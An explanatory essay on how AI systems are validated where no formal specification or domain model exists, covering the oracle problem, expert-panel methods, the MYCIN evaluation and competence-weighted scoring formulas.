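# Validating AI systems in domains without a formal domain model or accepted specification

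## Why some AI systems cannot be checked against a specification

Verification checks that a program meets its specification, an agreed written statement of what it must do, precise enough to compare outputs against. Validation checks that the program is the right one for its purpose, whether or not anyone has written a specification. Since the 1980s, writers on expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning) have described verification as "building the system right" and validation as "building the right system". *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021) takes its definition from an IEEE standard, under which validation ensures that a "stakeholder's true needs and expectations are met". A stakeholder is anyone whose needs or decisions the system affects. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation"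 more narrowly, for a test of how well a model performs on new data, which may be part of validation in the wider sense but is rarely all of it.

Verification works well for some programs. The specification of a sorting program, for example, is that the output contains exactly the items of the input, in ascending order. Anyone can check an output against this specification without knowing how the program works, and two people who check the same output will agree. With more effort, a mathematical proof can show that the program meets the specification for every possible input.

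For a program that reads a patient's symptoms, history and test results and returns a diagnosis, the matching line would be "return a correct diagnosis", but nobody can check an output against it without already knowing what is wrong with the patient. A domain model, which is a formal description of how the domain works from which one could derive the correct outputs, would help, but medicine has no such model for diagnosis as a whole. The same difficulty arises in tasks that require no expertise. Berry's *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of finding stop signs in photographs. "Return only images that contain stop signs" is a clear instruction, but no one can turn it into a formal test that picks out all such images and no others.

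### Where the right answers come from

A test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, gives this definition and traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. It also defines a perfect oracle, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer, but says that nobody can know it outside trivial cases. When no automatic oracle is adequate, the paper's last resort is a person, who may know expectations and norms that nobody wrote down.

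*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) suggests examining any oracle by asking what one would point to if somebody challenged its verdict. In the paper's example, a function that decides whether a year is a leap year returns "no" for 1900. The defence is a published rule that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. The paper lists seven possible sources of such authority, which are useful to try on the diagnostic program.

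Without a specification, testers need another source for judging whether a program's output is correct. The program's current code cannot show whether it is right, and an earlier version shows only what has changed. A crash is an obvious fault, but a program can run smoothly and still miss a pneumonia. Comparing it with a second diagnostic program can reveal disagreements but cannot settle them, and if both were trained on the same hospital's records, they may well make the same mistakes. The remaining sources are human judgement and the knowledge inside a large language model, which nobody can inspect as they would a written rule. Just over half of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed use no specification to reach their verdicts. Mughal and Bilal rank these sources by trustworthiness on conceptual grounds and did not measure error rates.

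Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, makes a related distinction between "technical" and "non-technical" systems. In a technical system, a mathematical condition on inputs and outputs determines correctness. For example, checking whether a temperature is below 24 degrees means comparing two numbers. In a non-technical system, somebody has to interpret the output. Language models are his main case. Even checking the answer "Paris" for the capital of France requires knowing what cities and countries are, though an atlas will settle it, as Sifakis more or less grants. His stronger examples are answers that should be fair or appropriate, where evaluators with different values may reach different verdicts and the oracle itself has no objective definition. Diagnosis seems to fall between these cases, since a biopsy settles some diagnoses but others stay open.

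### The target behaviour as a relation

A little notation makes the problem easier to state. Let I be the set of admissible inputs, such as patient records, and O the set of possible outputs, such as diagnoses or treatments. I × O is then the set of all pairs of an input and an output. The target behaviour, written R, is the set of those pairs that would be acceptable in the domain:

R ⊆ I × O

The system has its own set of pairs, S, each made up of an input and what the system actually returns for it. The system's fitness, also called its validity, is the degree to which S matches R.

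This formulation comes from a group of expert-system researchers in the late 1990s. Jantke, Knauf and Abel set it out at length in *A TURING Test Scenario to Estimate an AI System's Validity* (1997). Knauf, Jantke and colleagues, including Avelino Gonzalez and Ilka Philippow, gave a shorter version in *Fundamental Considerations of Competence Assessment for Validation* (1998). The group thought Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a computer from a person, was a poor test of intelligence but a rather good way to find out whether a system behaves as competently as experts do.

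R is a relation and not a function, because one input may have several acceptable outputs. Symptoms usually admit more than one interpretation, and most chess positions offer more than one reasonable move. Suppose that treatments a and b are both acceptable for patient 1, and only c is acceptable for patient 2. Then

R = {(1, a), (1, b), (2, c)}

A system that returns treatment b for patient 1 and treatment c for patient 2 is correct, although its S is smaller than R. If the testers had stored treatment a as the only right answer for patient 1, they would have counted b as an error, even though any doctor would accept it.

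Knauf and colleagues therefore require a usable system to be both consistent and complete. A system is consistent if every answer it gives is acceptable (S ⊆ R). It is complete if S and R cover the same inputs, so that it gives at least one answer wherever an acceptable one exists. Both conditions are necessary. A system that treats patient 1 with a and returns nothing for patient 2 is consistent but incomplete, while one that returns c for both is complete but inconsistent. A system that never answers is also consistent, but it is useless. Users normally don't need the ideal, S = R, in which the system can give every acceptable answer.

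Nobody has R, the correct behavior against which S is compared. S is fully formal, since one can run the program and record its outputs, but R may be partly beyond formal description. Knauf and colleagues conclude that the conditions are usually undecidable or at least infeasible to check. R can also change over time, as when doctors abandon a treatment they once accepted.

A specification can be precise even if no one can state it. Jantke and colleagues point out that chess has a finite number of positions, so a formal condition must exist that determines whether a given move belongs to a winning strategy. No one knows this condition, and it may be too complex to use. Sifakis counts chess programs among his technical systems, which is right for checking the legality of a move or the result of a game, but much less helpful for judging a quiet move in the middle of a game. In medicine, it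 is doubtful that R is even as definite as it is in chess.

Single input-output pairs also leave out the sequence of a consultation, where the right next question depends on what the patient has already answered. Knauf and colleagues therefore sketch a generalisation in which the target is a set of sequences of input-output pairs. This generalisation has the same difficulties, with far more cases to consider.

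Jantke and colleagues argue that there is no domain model to derive R from because, if one existed, the designers would already have used it to build the system, "obviating the need for a knowledge-based system". They add that developers store knowledge separately from the rest of the program so that they can change it, and that they need to change it because it is not yet correct.

The argument is a little too strong. Chess has complete and simple rules, but programmers still had to build systems that play by judgement, because deriving the best move takes too much computation. The argument therefore holds only for models that can produce answers with a practical amount of computation. That version fits medicine well. Physiology and pharmacology have many partial models, such as those of how fast the kidneys clear a drug. Developers can build these into a system, but none of them can derive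 the set of acceptable diagnoses from a patient's record.

### The proposal to write the specification anyway

People have tried to work with experts, such as doctors, to write the missing specifications. In 1996 Meseguer and Preece argued for doing this with knowledge-based systems, which hold an expert's knowledge as explicit rules, in *Assessing the Role of Formal Specifications in Verification and Validation*. Developers of these systems rarely had a specification because nobody understood the task well at the start, so they built prototypes until one seemed acceptable. Meseguer and Preece objected that this invites bias and leaves it unclear what the finished system does.

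The automatic checkers of the time did not make up for the lack of a specification. They looked for rules that contradicted each other, formed loops or could never apply. Meseguer and Preece compare this to checking that a numerical program never overflows. Such checks are useful, but a consistent set of rules can still give totally wrong answers.

Their remedy began with an informal "conceptual model" of the task, which developers and domain experts would refine step by step into a formal specification. Developers could write it in a general-purpose specification language such as Z or VDM, or in one made for knowledge-based systems, such as KARL or DESIRE. A "black box" specification would give the required relation between inputs and outputs, and a "glass box" specification would also describe how the system should reach its results. Developers could then verify the program against both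 and derive test cases from them.

Meseguer and Preece report that proofs in the general-purpose languages took a great deal of labour and that some typical tasks could not be formally specified at all. Domain experts find formal notation hard, so Meseguer and Preece expect them to inspect the semi-formal model instead. The doctor then judges a different text from the one the verifier checks, and someone still has to decide whether either text captures good medicine. Where a domain has no definition of correct behaviour, Meseguer and Preece fall back on testing against a consensus of several human experts.

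They correctly reply that, strictly speaking, no validation is possible without some specification, and that comparing a program with a doctor assumes an unwritten requirement that the program should do as the doctor does. But like "return a correct diagnosis", that requirement can't be applied without a doctor.

The labour is much less of an obstacle now that language models write specifications, code and proofs, but the specifications can still be wrong. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) explains that a theorem prover can settle whether code meets a specification once the specification captures what the user wants, and that type checking catches malformed specifications but does not establish that a specification captures what the user wants. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites work by Misu and colleagues in which specifications that a verifier had accepted often had the wrong meaning.

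Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is correct. In one of his examples, a language model wrote a specification for a program that should return the elements common to two lists. The specification required that every element of the result occur in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it whatever the inputs. The repair is to require that an element be in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

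Lahiri catches such errors by checking whether the specification accepts input and output pairs known to be right and rejects them once the outputs are altered. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right result is [2, 3]. The faulty specification accepts this but also accepts an empty list. Across the full evaluation, this kind of check found three mislabelled and two inconsistent specifications that human labelling had missed. In a small study with 15 professional developers, users of a related tool approved or rejected sample tests, and the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%.

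These gains depend on a user who can recognise the right answer at sight, as anyone can when checking which numbers two short lists share. In diagnosis, the corresponding examples would pair patients with acceptable diagnoses. These pairs would be a sample of R, and an expert would have to vouch for each one. Writing a specification therefore still requires expert judgement, though it may concentrate that judgement on fewer cases. This has some value because an expert can often judge a case without being able to state the rule.

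### What medicine can write down, and what fills the gap

Parts of medicine do have rules that a program can check, such as dose arithmetic and absolute contraindications. If the dose of a drug is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, a 20 kg child should get 300 mg, and an output of 3,000 mg is wrong. An absolute contraindication is a circumstance in which nobody should give a certain treatment. For example, isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, is ruled out in pregnancy, so a program can reject any output that recommends it for a pregnant patient.

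Let C be the set of pairs that satisfy every such rule. If the rules are right, R lies inside C, and any pair outside C is an error that can be found without an expert. But C is far larger than R and includes errors such as a correctly calculated dose of the wrong drug. The check also depends on the patient's record, so it will pass a prescription that is dangerous in pregnancy if nobody recorded the pregnancy.

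For everything else, Berry proposes a looser kind of specification that consists of measures, acceptable values for them and a description of the setting where people will use the system. His stop-sign example shows why the setting matters. In it, 200 of 1,000 images contain a stop sign, and a program returns 400 images, including 190 of those 200. The program has found 95% of the images with signs (its recall), but only 47.5% of the images it returned contain one (its precision). This is acceptable for collecting training images, because a person can remove the false ones from 400 images faster than they can search all 1,000. In a self-driving car, the same error rate would make the car brake repeatedly for signs that are not there. Berry would base the thresholds on how well people do the same task, and he accepts that the final decision is a matter of engineering judgement. He also asks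 what to do when one measure just misses its threshold and the rest pass.

People validated AI systems in varied ways before today's language models arrived. Myllyaho and colleagues searched four databases up to March 2020 and found 90 papers that described validating a practical AI system. They sorted the methods into four types, and some papers used more than one.

| Type of validation | What the developers do | Papers |
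|---|---|---|
| Trial | Run the system in its real setting or a close copy | 55 |
| Simulation | Run it, or parts of it, in an artificial environment | 31 |
| Model-centred | Test the AI model on data, apart from the rest of the system | 15 |
| Expert opinion | Ask outside specialists to judge the system or compare it with them | 3 |

Seven of the 90 papers concerned medical systems. The review lists none of them under expert opinion, but at least one relied on experts' judgment. It describes a trial of a computer game that screens children for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. After the children played, the program predicted which of them had the disorder, and the researchers compared its predictions with the children's medical diagnoses. The review reasonably classifies this as a trial, but clinicians had made the diagnoses that served as the right answers. If they had misdiagnosed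 a child whom the program classified correctly, the trial would have counted an error against the program.

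## What a panel of experts can and cannot certify

In the trial of the screening game, the clinicians' diagnoses took the place of R. More generally, Jantke and colleagues treat experts as intermediaries of this kind. Testers compare the system with what experts know about the domain, so the result is only as good as that knowledge.

Let Eᵢ be expert i's knowledge, the set of input-output pairs whose outputs are answers the expert would give. Knauf and colleagues call an expert competent if the expert meets the same two conditions they set for systems, consistency (Eᵢ ⊆ R) and completeness (at least one answer for every input that R covers). An omniscient expert knows every acceptable answer, so Eᵢ = R.

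For a panel of n experts, the same conditions apply to their pooled knowledge:

E = E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ

A cardiologist and a dermatologist may each be incomplete yet together cover all the test cases. But E also contains any unacceptable pair that even one member holds, so adding a member can make the panel more complete but never more consistent. Knauf and colleagues assume the panel as a whole is omniscient and use E as their estimate of R, though they concede that finding even a competent panel may be unrealistic.

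*Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems* (Knauf, Philippow and colleagues, 2000) identifies two gaps between the domain and the system. The first is between the domain itself, R, and the experts' knowledge, and the second is between the experts' knowledge and the system's actual behaviour, S. Testers can measure the second gap by running the system on a set of cases and asking the experts about its answers. To measure the first, they would need access to R, which, according to the paper, "earthly creatures like humans" do not have.

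Suppose a system passes if all its answers lie in E. A pass proves the answers acceptable only if the panel is consistent (E ⊆ R). A failure proves that the system made an error only if the panel knows every acceptable answer (R ⊆ E). A competent panel may still reject some acceptable answers, because competence requires it to know only one per case.

### An example with two experts

Take again the two patients for whom R = {(1, a), (1, b), (2, c)}, and suppose the panel has two members:

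E₁ = {(1, a), (2, c)}

E₂ = {(1, b), (2, c)}

Both experts are competent, but neither is omniscient. Expert 1 alone would reject the valid system that gives b to patient 1 and c to patient 2, because b is not in E₁. With both experts on the panel, E equals R and the system passes.

Now suppose both experts wrongly believe that patient 2 should get treatment d. Then E = {(1, a), (1, b), (2, d)}, so the panel accepts d for patient 2 and rejects the correct treatment.

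| System's answers for patients 1 and 2 | Acceptable in fact? | Expert 1 alone | Both experts | Both experts, sharing the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | Yes | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| b and c | Yes | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| a and d | No | Fail | Fail | Pass |

If only expert 1 believed in d, the pooled set would contain both c and d for patient 2, so a system that answered d would still pass. But the experts would have disagreed, and somebody could ask why. When both believe in d, the results contain no sign that anything is wrong.

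Knauf and colleagues conclude that validation can certify only that a system is "at least as competent as some specified team of human experts". They add that one can interpret the result only in relation to the experts involved, the questions asked and how the answers were evaluated. Even "at least" seems slightly too strong, because the test counts any answer outside E against the system and so cannot show that it is better than the panel.

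Jantke and colleagues remark that there must be good chess moves that no expert knows, and that it would make no sense to call a program invalid for not knowing them either. That is fair, but a program that plays such a move is a harder case, because a panel that relies on its own knowledge will mark the move as a mistake. Jantke and colleagues mention experiments as an alternative to the panel's judgment. A chess program can try a move nobody has tried and see whether it wins.

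### Errors that the whole panel shares

Advice about peanuts shows how this can happen in medicine. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended that infants with an allergic parent or sibling avoid peanuts until age three. *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity* traces the recommendation to indirect evidence, such as a study in which parents of allergic children more often reported giving them peanut products early, though those parents may have been more likely to remember doing so. *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy* attributes the recommendation to expert opinion only.

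A second panel from another country would probably have agreed with the first. *Food allergies around the world* describes guidelines from many countries that told parents to avoid allergenic foods such as peanut, and reports the trial that overturned this advice in 2015. Researchers randomly assigned 640 high-risk infants to eat peanut protein every week or to avoid it until the age of five. At that age, 17.2% of the group that avoided peanut were allergic to it, compared with 3.2% of the group that ate it.

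In 2001, most expert panels would have failed a program that recommended early peanuts and passed one that recommended waiting. R was presumably the same before and after the trial, and only the experts' knowledge changed. Differences in feeding practices had already provided a clue. *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* reports that Jewish children in Britain, who usually avoided peanuts in their first year, had ten times the allergy rate of Jewish children in Israel, who commonly ate peanut snacks from about seven months.

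Shared errors also reduce the benefit of a larger panel. If judges are each right more often than not and err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the panel grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far a panel of nine language models falls short of this. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, Kohli took the majority label of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The number of independent votes to which k judges amount is

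n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If φ is 0, nine judges count as nine, and if φ is 1 they count as one. Kohli found a φ of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one pair, on average. When all nine models gave the same label, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Human annotators did better, with ten labels worth roughly four to six independent votes. But this comparison favors the humans, because Kohli's method treats the majority label of the 100 annotators as correct. The human figure therefore leaves out mistakes shared by most annotators, which are the errors that matter most here.

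Jantke and colleagues advise testers to choose, as far as possible, experts who hold different and even contrary views and who did not help build the system. Contrary views make it more likely that a mistake will show up as a disagreement. Designers may have built their own false beliefs into the system, and they will approve those mistakes if they judge it. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a test of medical AI in simulated consultations, lacked this safeguard. Physicians affiliated with the project reviewed the cases and scoring, and their review was neither blinded nor independent. The paper therefore warns against reading its scores as direct measurements of clinical correctness.

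Choosing panelists from different organizations does not guarantee that they will make different errors. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of models with the most similar mistakes each combined models from different companies. Doctors from different hospitals may likewise make similar errors because they learned from the same textbook.

In the evaluation of MYCIN, an early expert system for treating infections, one group of experts solved the test cases and another rated the solutions. *A Framework for Validation of Rule-Based Systems* (Knauf, Gonzalez and Abel, 2002) uses a single panel for both jobs, because the experts' anonymous ratings of each other give some indication of how competent each of them is. But a belief shared by the whole panel then affects both the solutions and the ratings.

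### Recognising an answer one could not have given

The limit may be too strict, because people can often recognise a good answer that they would not have found. Jantke and colleagues themselves call judging a solution a totally different job from finding one, and accept that an expert who has no solution may still be certain whether someone else's is right.

Let Aᵢ be the set of pairs that expert i accepts on seeing them. In the example, expert 1 would give patient 1 treatment a, but might well agree on reading b that it is just as good. If so, A₁ contains (1, b), and the valid system no longer fails when judged by expert 1 alone. What the panel can certify now depends on what its members would accept, which is usually a good deal more than what they would have answered. Asking what experts would accept doesn't correct the shared error, because an expert who is convinced that patient 2 needs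 d will reject c unless it comes with evidence that changes the expert's mind. Aᵢ can also include wrong answers that merely look good.

One formal result seems to contradict the idea of validation by experts. In *Towards TCS Concepts for Characterizing Expertise in Learning Systems Validation*, Grieser, Jantke and Lange studied programs that learn a mathematical function from examples. The learner receives the function's values one at a time and repeatedly guesses a computer program that would produce them all. It succeeds if its guesses settle on a correct program. An expert validating the learner must judge these guesses, and the hard part is telling whether a guessed program will return a value for every possible input. Grieser and colleagues proved that anyone able to validate all such learners could also learn every function of this kind without them. They take this as evidence that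 "validation is not simpler than doing the job itself".

The theorem is about an expert who can judge every learner on every learnable problem, which is much more than a doctor needs to judge one treatment for one patient. It also does not account for time. Anyone who can recognise an acceptable answer could in principle produce one by checking every possible answer in turn. For a sudoku this would take far too long, while checking a completed grid takes a minute. So a panel can certify answers that its members lacked the time or imagination to find, but not answers whose merit they cannot judge, and diagnosis involves some of both.

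In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with the passages it cited. In 171 cases the physician had been wrong and the system was right, and the physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of them (64.3%). In 48 cases the physician had been right and the system was wrong, and the physicians kept their right answer in 31 of them (64.6%) but gave it up in the other 17.

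Some of the switching may have been due to deference to the system or to second thoughts. The physicians also judged whether each cited passage supported the system's answer. When they thought at least one did, they adopted right answers in 77% of cases and abandoned their own right answers in 65% (15 of 23). When they saw no support, they did so in 34% and 8% of cases. The groups were small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally, but in these data an apparently supportive passage did little to help physicians tell right answers from wrong ones. With the system's help, physicians were more accurate than before but no more accurate than the system itself.

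Judges can prefer a machine's work to an expert's. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five internists read pairs of differential diagnoses, which list the possible causes of a patient's illness with the reasons for each. In each pair, an AI system called CaBot wrote one and a physician who had discussed the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote the other. The internists correctly identified the author as AI or human in only 16 of 62 attempts. On a subset of 22 cases, they also rated CaBot higher for overall quality, justification, citations and how well it engaged learners. Graded ratings like these can place a system above an expert, which a test of membership in E cannot do. But they measure physicians' opinions of a differential, and a persuasive differential may omit the disease the patient has.

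### Judging whole consultations

A panel that judges each answer separately can miss errors in how the steps of a consultation follow one another. Jantke and colleagues observe that chess players who reach the same position with different strategies in mind may choose different next moves.

B is the set of acceptable sequences, which replaces R. These sequences may be infinite, because nobody can say in advance how long an interaction will last. An expert's knowledge consists of finite sequences, and the expert is consistent if each of them is the beginning of some sequence in B. For example, a patient reports a headache, the system asks how quickly it started, the patient answers "within seconds", and the system sends the patient to an emergency department. A panel could accept this as the start of a good consultation.

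A panel reviewing the beginning of a consultation has found an error if no acceptable consultation could start that way. Otherwise, the panel knows only that the system could still finish well, and the system's next reply may make that impossible.

Completeness also becomes weaker, because the definition requires only that every input in B occur somewhere in the expert's sequences. An expert who has considered a sudden headache in one patient has therefore covered "sudden headache", even if they have never considered it in a patient who has just mentioned taking blood thinners. A stricter definition would require an answer for every history, but with ten possible inputs at each turn, there are 100,000 possible histories after five turns.

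Grieser and colleagues describe validation as a dialogue that can continue indefinitely. The tester keeps adding cases and the expert keeps giving verdicts. Validation succeeds if, for every function that is tested indefinitely, the unfavourable verdicts eventually stop. No finite number of rounds can show that they have stopped for good, so every statement of validity made during the dialogue is approximate.

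The system's user also affects the course of a consultation. Jantke and colleagues propose testing the operator and the system as a pair. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians worked with an AI system in roughly this way, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with its help. A panel that rated only the system's answers could have caught the wrong ones, but not how often a wrong answer led a physician to abandon a correct one.

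## Running a blinded expert panel, step by step

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested how well MYCIN chose drugs for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, before the laboratory had identified the microbe. An earlier study of its advice on blood infections had produced encouraging results, but they were hard to interpret because the judges knew whose advice they were reading and disagreed about the best treatment. Blinding could address the bias that came from knowing the source, but judges could still disagree about treatment.

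A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The set had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial cases, with no more than three viral. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student) each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The eight people could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. The treatment the hospital had actually given was the tenth prescription for each case.

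The judges were eight specialists from other institutions who had all published on the management of meningitis. For each case, they wrote their own recommendation and then rated the ten prescriptions, which the researchers had put into a standard format and a random order. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The judges did not know that one of the prescribers was a program.

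| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable (of 80) | Cases accepted by at least five judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

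MYCIN came first, but only by two ratings out of 80. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the judges rated all ten prescribers equally, but the ten included a student, so this result does not show that MYCIN was better than the best specialists. Yu and colleagues say only that it "compares favorably" with them.

The judges disagreed with the specialists and with one another. They rejected 44.5% of the prescriptions written by the five faculty specialists, three of whom were qualified to be judges themselves. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin alone. The other four judges would have added chloramphenicol, and they rated MYCIN's prescription unacceptable. MYCIN's 65% therefore makes sense only next to the scores that the same judges gave to people, and it doesn't mean that MYCIN was wrong a third of the time. This is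 a good reason to include human answers in the test. Yu and colleagues expected more agreement on routine cases.

They also checked whether each prescription would have worked against the microbe that the laboratory eventually found. By this measure, the lowest-rated faculty member did better than the highest-rated one, who missed a treatable infection. But a doctor can do well on this measure by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs to cover every likely microbe. The county hospital's doctors gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

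O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Performing and Managing Expert System Validation*, give two reasons for hiding the source of each answer from the judges. Judges who know that an answer came from a computer may expect too little of it or, more likely, too much. They may also mark down a human rival or someone from another school of thought, so blinding also protects the people being compared.

Unlike scoring a system against an expert's old answers, a blind comparison also doesn't require assuming that the expert was right. One of the two authors had worked on a personnel selection system whose validation turned up several cases in which the earlier expert had missed or misread something and the system had decided correctly. Scoring against the old decisions would have counted those cases as the system's errors.

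### Choosing the test cases

Knauf, Jantke, Gonzalez and their collaborators developed this kind of evaluation into a general procedure for rule-based systems. It has five steps: generate test cases; have the experts and the system solve them, then have the experts rate all the answers; evaluate the ratings; state how valid the system is; and repair its rules. The repaired system can then go through the same steps again.

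Testing every combination of inputs is rarely possible, since ten inputs with five possible values each give 9,765,625 combinations. Knauf, Gonzalez and Jantke (1999), in *Validating Rule-Based Systems*, reduce the number in two stages. In the first, a program analyses the system's rules to find which outputs depend on which inputs, and at what values an input begins to matter. If the rules only check whether a patient's temperature is above 38 °C, then 36.5 °C and 37.2 °C lead to the same result and one of them is enough. If temperature has no bearing on a stomach ulcer, the test cases for ulcers don't need to vary it.

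This should leave a set of cases that reveals the same errors as the full set, but it is usually still too big. The second stage therefore scores each remaining case by criteria that may come from the domain, the users or the panel, and keeps the cases that matter most. Knauf and colleagues accept that this reduces coverage somewhat.

Knauf and colleagues tried the first stage on a program with 71 rules for identifying birds in Florida. They made 36 faulty versions, each with a single deliberate error, and treated the original program as an expert who was always right. The test cases exposed 26 of the errors. They thought simple changes to how they generated cases would catch nine of the other ten. The last was an error of omission, which they considered undetectable by this method.

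That one missed error points to a general weakness, which is that the test cases come from the system's own rules. If the developers of a diagnostic program never thought to ask about recent travel, no test case will mention it. Real patients, like those in the MYCIN evaluation, can have circumstances the developers didn't anticipate. The analysis also needs explicit rules, which a neural network doesn't have.

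However testers find their cases, the mix affects the score. O'Keefe and O'Leary care more about how well the cases cover the range of problems than how many there are. In their example, a program that predicts bankruptcy could classify 90 to 95% of firms correctly while finding no more than a quarter to a half of those that fail, because 95 to 98% of firms survive any given year. Difficult cases like MYCIN's avoid this problem, but a score on them doesn't estimate how the system would do with the next ten patients.

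Past cases can be misleading because an expert's decision may have helped cause the outcome. If a bank's expert predicted that a company would do badly and the bank withdrew its support, the company's later troubles don't show that the expert was right. Invented cases avoid this problem, but O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that developers will be tempted to write ones that suit the system.

### Solving, shuffling and rating

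In the second step, n experts and the system each solve all m test cases, which produces m(n + 1) answers. Experts who have no answer can reply "unknown". Someone then removes the names but keeps a key showing who gave each answer. Jantke and colleagues advise shuffling the answers within each case so that the experts can compare them side by side, and using a new order for every case so that nobody can work out which position is the system's.

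Each expert rates every answer as correct (r = 1) or incorrect (r = 0) and says whether they are sure of the rating (c = 1) or not (c = 0). They can also decline to rate an answer. Their own answers are included without a name, and an expert who wrote something unusual will presumably recognise it.

With 42 cases, a panel of three experts requires 168 answers and 504 ratings, and a panel of six requires 1,764 ratings. The MYCIN judges produced 800 ratings for ten cases, and Yu and colleagues say they kept the number of cases small because of the time this took. Putting all the answers into a common format also takes time. A common format probably matters even more with language models, because their phrasing and layout can be easy to recognise.

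### Weighting experts by competence

The third step turns the ratings into a score for each case. Jantke and colleagues do not count all experts equally. They estimate a "local competence" for each expert on each test case, because a specialist may know one kind of case well and another badly. It has five components, each between 0 and 1:

competence = (self-estimate + certainty + consistency + stability) / 6 + colleagues' ratings / 3

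The table defines the components and shows the competence calculation for two imaginary experts. The first is sure of everything, but every colleague is certain this expert's answer is wrong. The second is unsure of everything, but every colleague is certain this expert's answer is right.

| Component | How to calculate it | Weight | Confident expert, rejected by colleagues | Hesitant expert, supported by colleagues |
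|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-estimate | Half for giving an answer other than "unknown", half for the share of the other answers that the expert was willing to rate | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| Certainty | Share of the other answers that the expert rated with certainty | 1/6 | 1 | 0 |
| Consistency | 1 if the expert rated their own anonymous answer correct | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| Stability | 1 if the expert was certain of that rating | 1/6 | 1 | 0 |
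| Colleagues' ratings | Share of "correct" among the ratings that colleagues gave this answer with certainty | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Competence** | | | **0.67** | **0.67** |

The validity of the system's answer to a case, v, is then the average of the experts' ratings of it, weighted by competence and leaving out any rating of which the expert was unsure:

v = Σ(cpt · c · r) / Σ(cpt · c)

Here cpt is an expert's competence, and r and c are the rating that the expert gave the system's answer and the certainty of that rating. Suppose three experts have competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. All are certain, and only the first thinks that the system is right. Then

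v = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.5

An unweighted average would be 0.33. If the second expert still thinks the system is wrong but is no longer sure, that rating drops out, and v rises from an even split to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, which looks like solid approval. If all three experts were unsure, the formula would divide by zero and give no result.

Jantke and colleagues sort the components into three groups (self-estimate with certainty, consistency with stability, and colleagues' ratings) and give each group a third of the weight because they found no reason to prefer one to another. These weights are arbitrary, since a different grouping would have produced different ones. Where questions with known answers exist, one could instead test the experts on them and weight each expert by performance.

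Confidence also counts for too much. The two experts in the table get equal scores, although one has convinced every colleague and the other has convinced none. In practice the hesitant expert scores lower, because an expert who is unsure of every answer is also unsure of the system's, and that rating is not counted. The consistency component also penalises learning. An expert who reads a colleague's better answer and then marks their own as wrong loses a sixth of a point, even though the purpose of the rating session is to recognise better answers.

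Colleagues' ratings, on the other hand, favour the majority. Suppose that a panel of three had met in 2001 to judge a system that recommended giving infants peanuts early. Two of the experts recommend avoiding peanuts, the third agrees with the system, and all three are certain of every rating. Both colleagues reject the third expert's answer, so that expert's competence is 0.67. The other two each have one colleague's support, which gives them 0.83. The system's validity is then

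v = 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.83 + 0.83) = 0.29

Without the weights it would have been 0.33. The change is small but in the wrong direction. The expert who was right also gets the lowest competence score on the panel.

In *The Power of Experience*, Knauf, Tsuruta and colleagues (2004) extend the formula to experts who miss part of the work by counting most missing components as zero. They reason that overrating a wrong answer does more harm than underrating a right one, so it is safer to underestimate an expert's competence. This doesn't follow, because v is a weighted average, and reducing one expert's weight moves the result towards the others' ratings. If the second expert in the first example had rated the answers without having solved the case, their estimated competence would fall from 0.6 to at most 0.17, and v would rise from 0.5 to about 0.66, making the system look better. Knauf and colleagues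 do advise care with the competence estimates, because the data behind them may be incomplete or unrepresentative and because the estimates are judgements about colleagues.

### Stating how valid the system is

The simplest overall result is the average of v over all test cases. Jantke and colleagues call a system valid if this average reaches a minimum value, which depends on the domain and the users.

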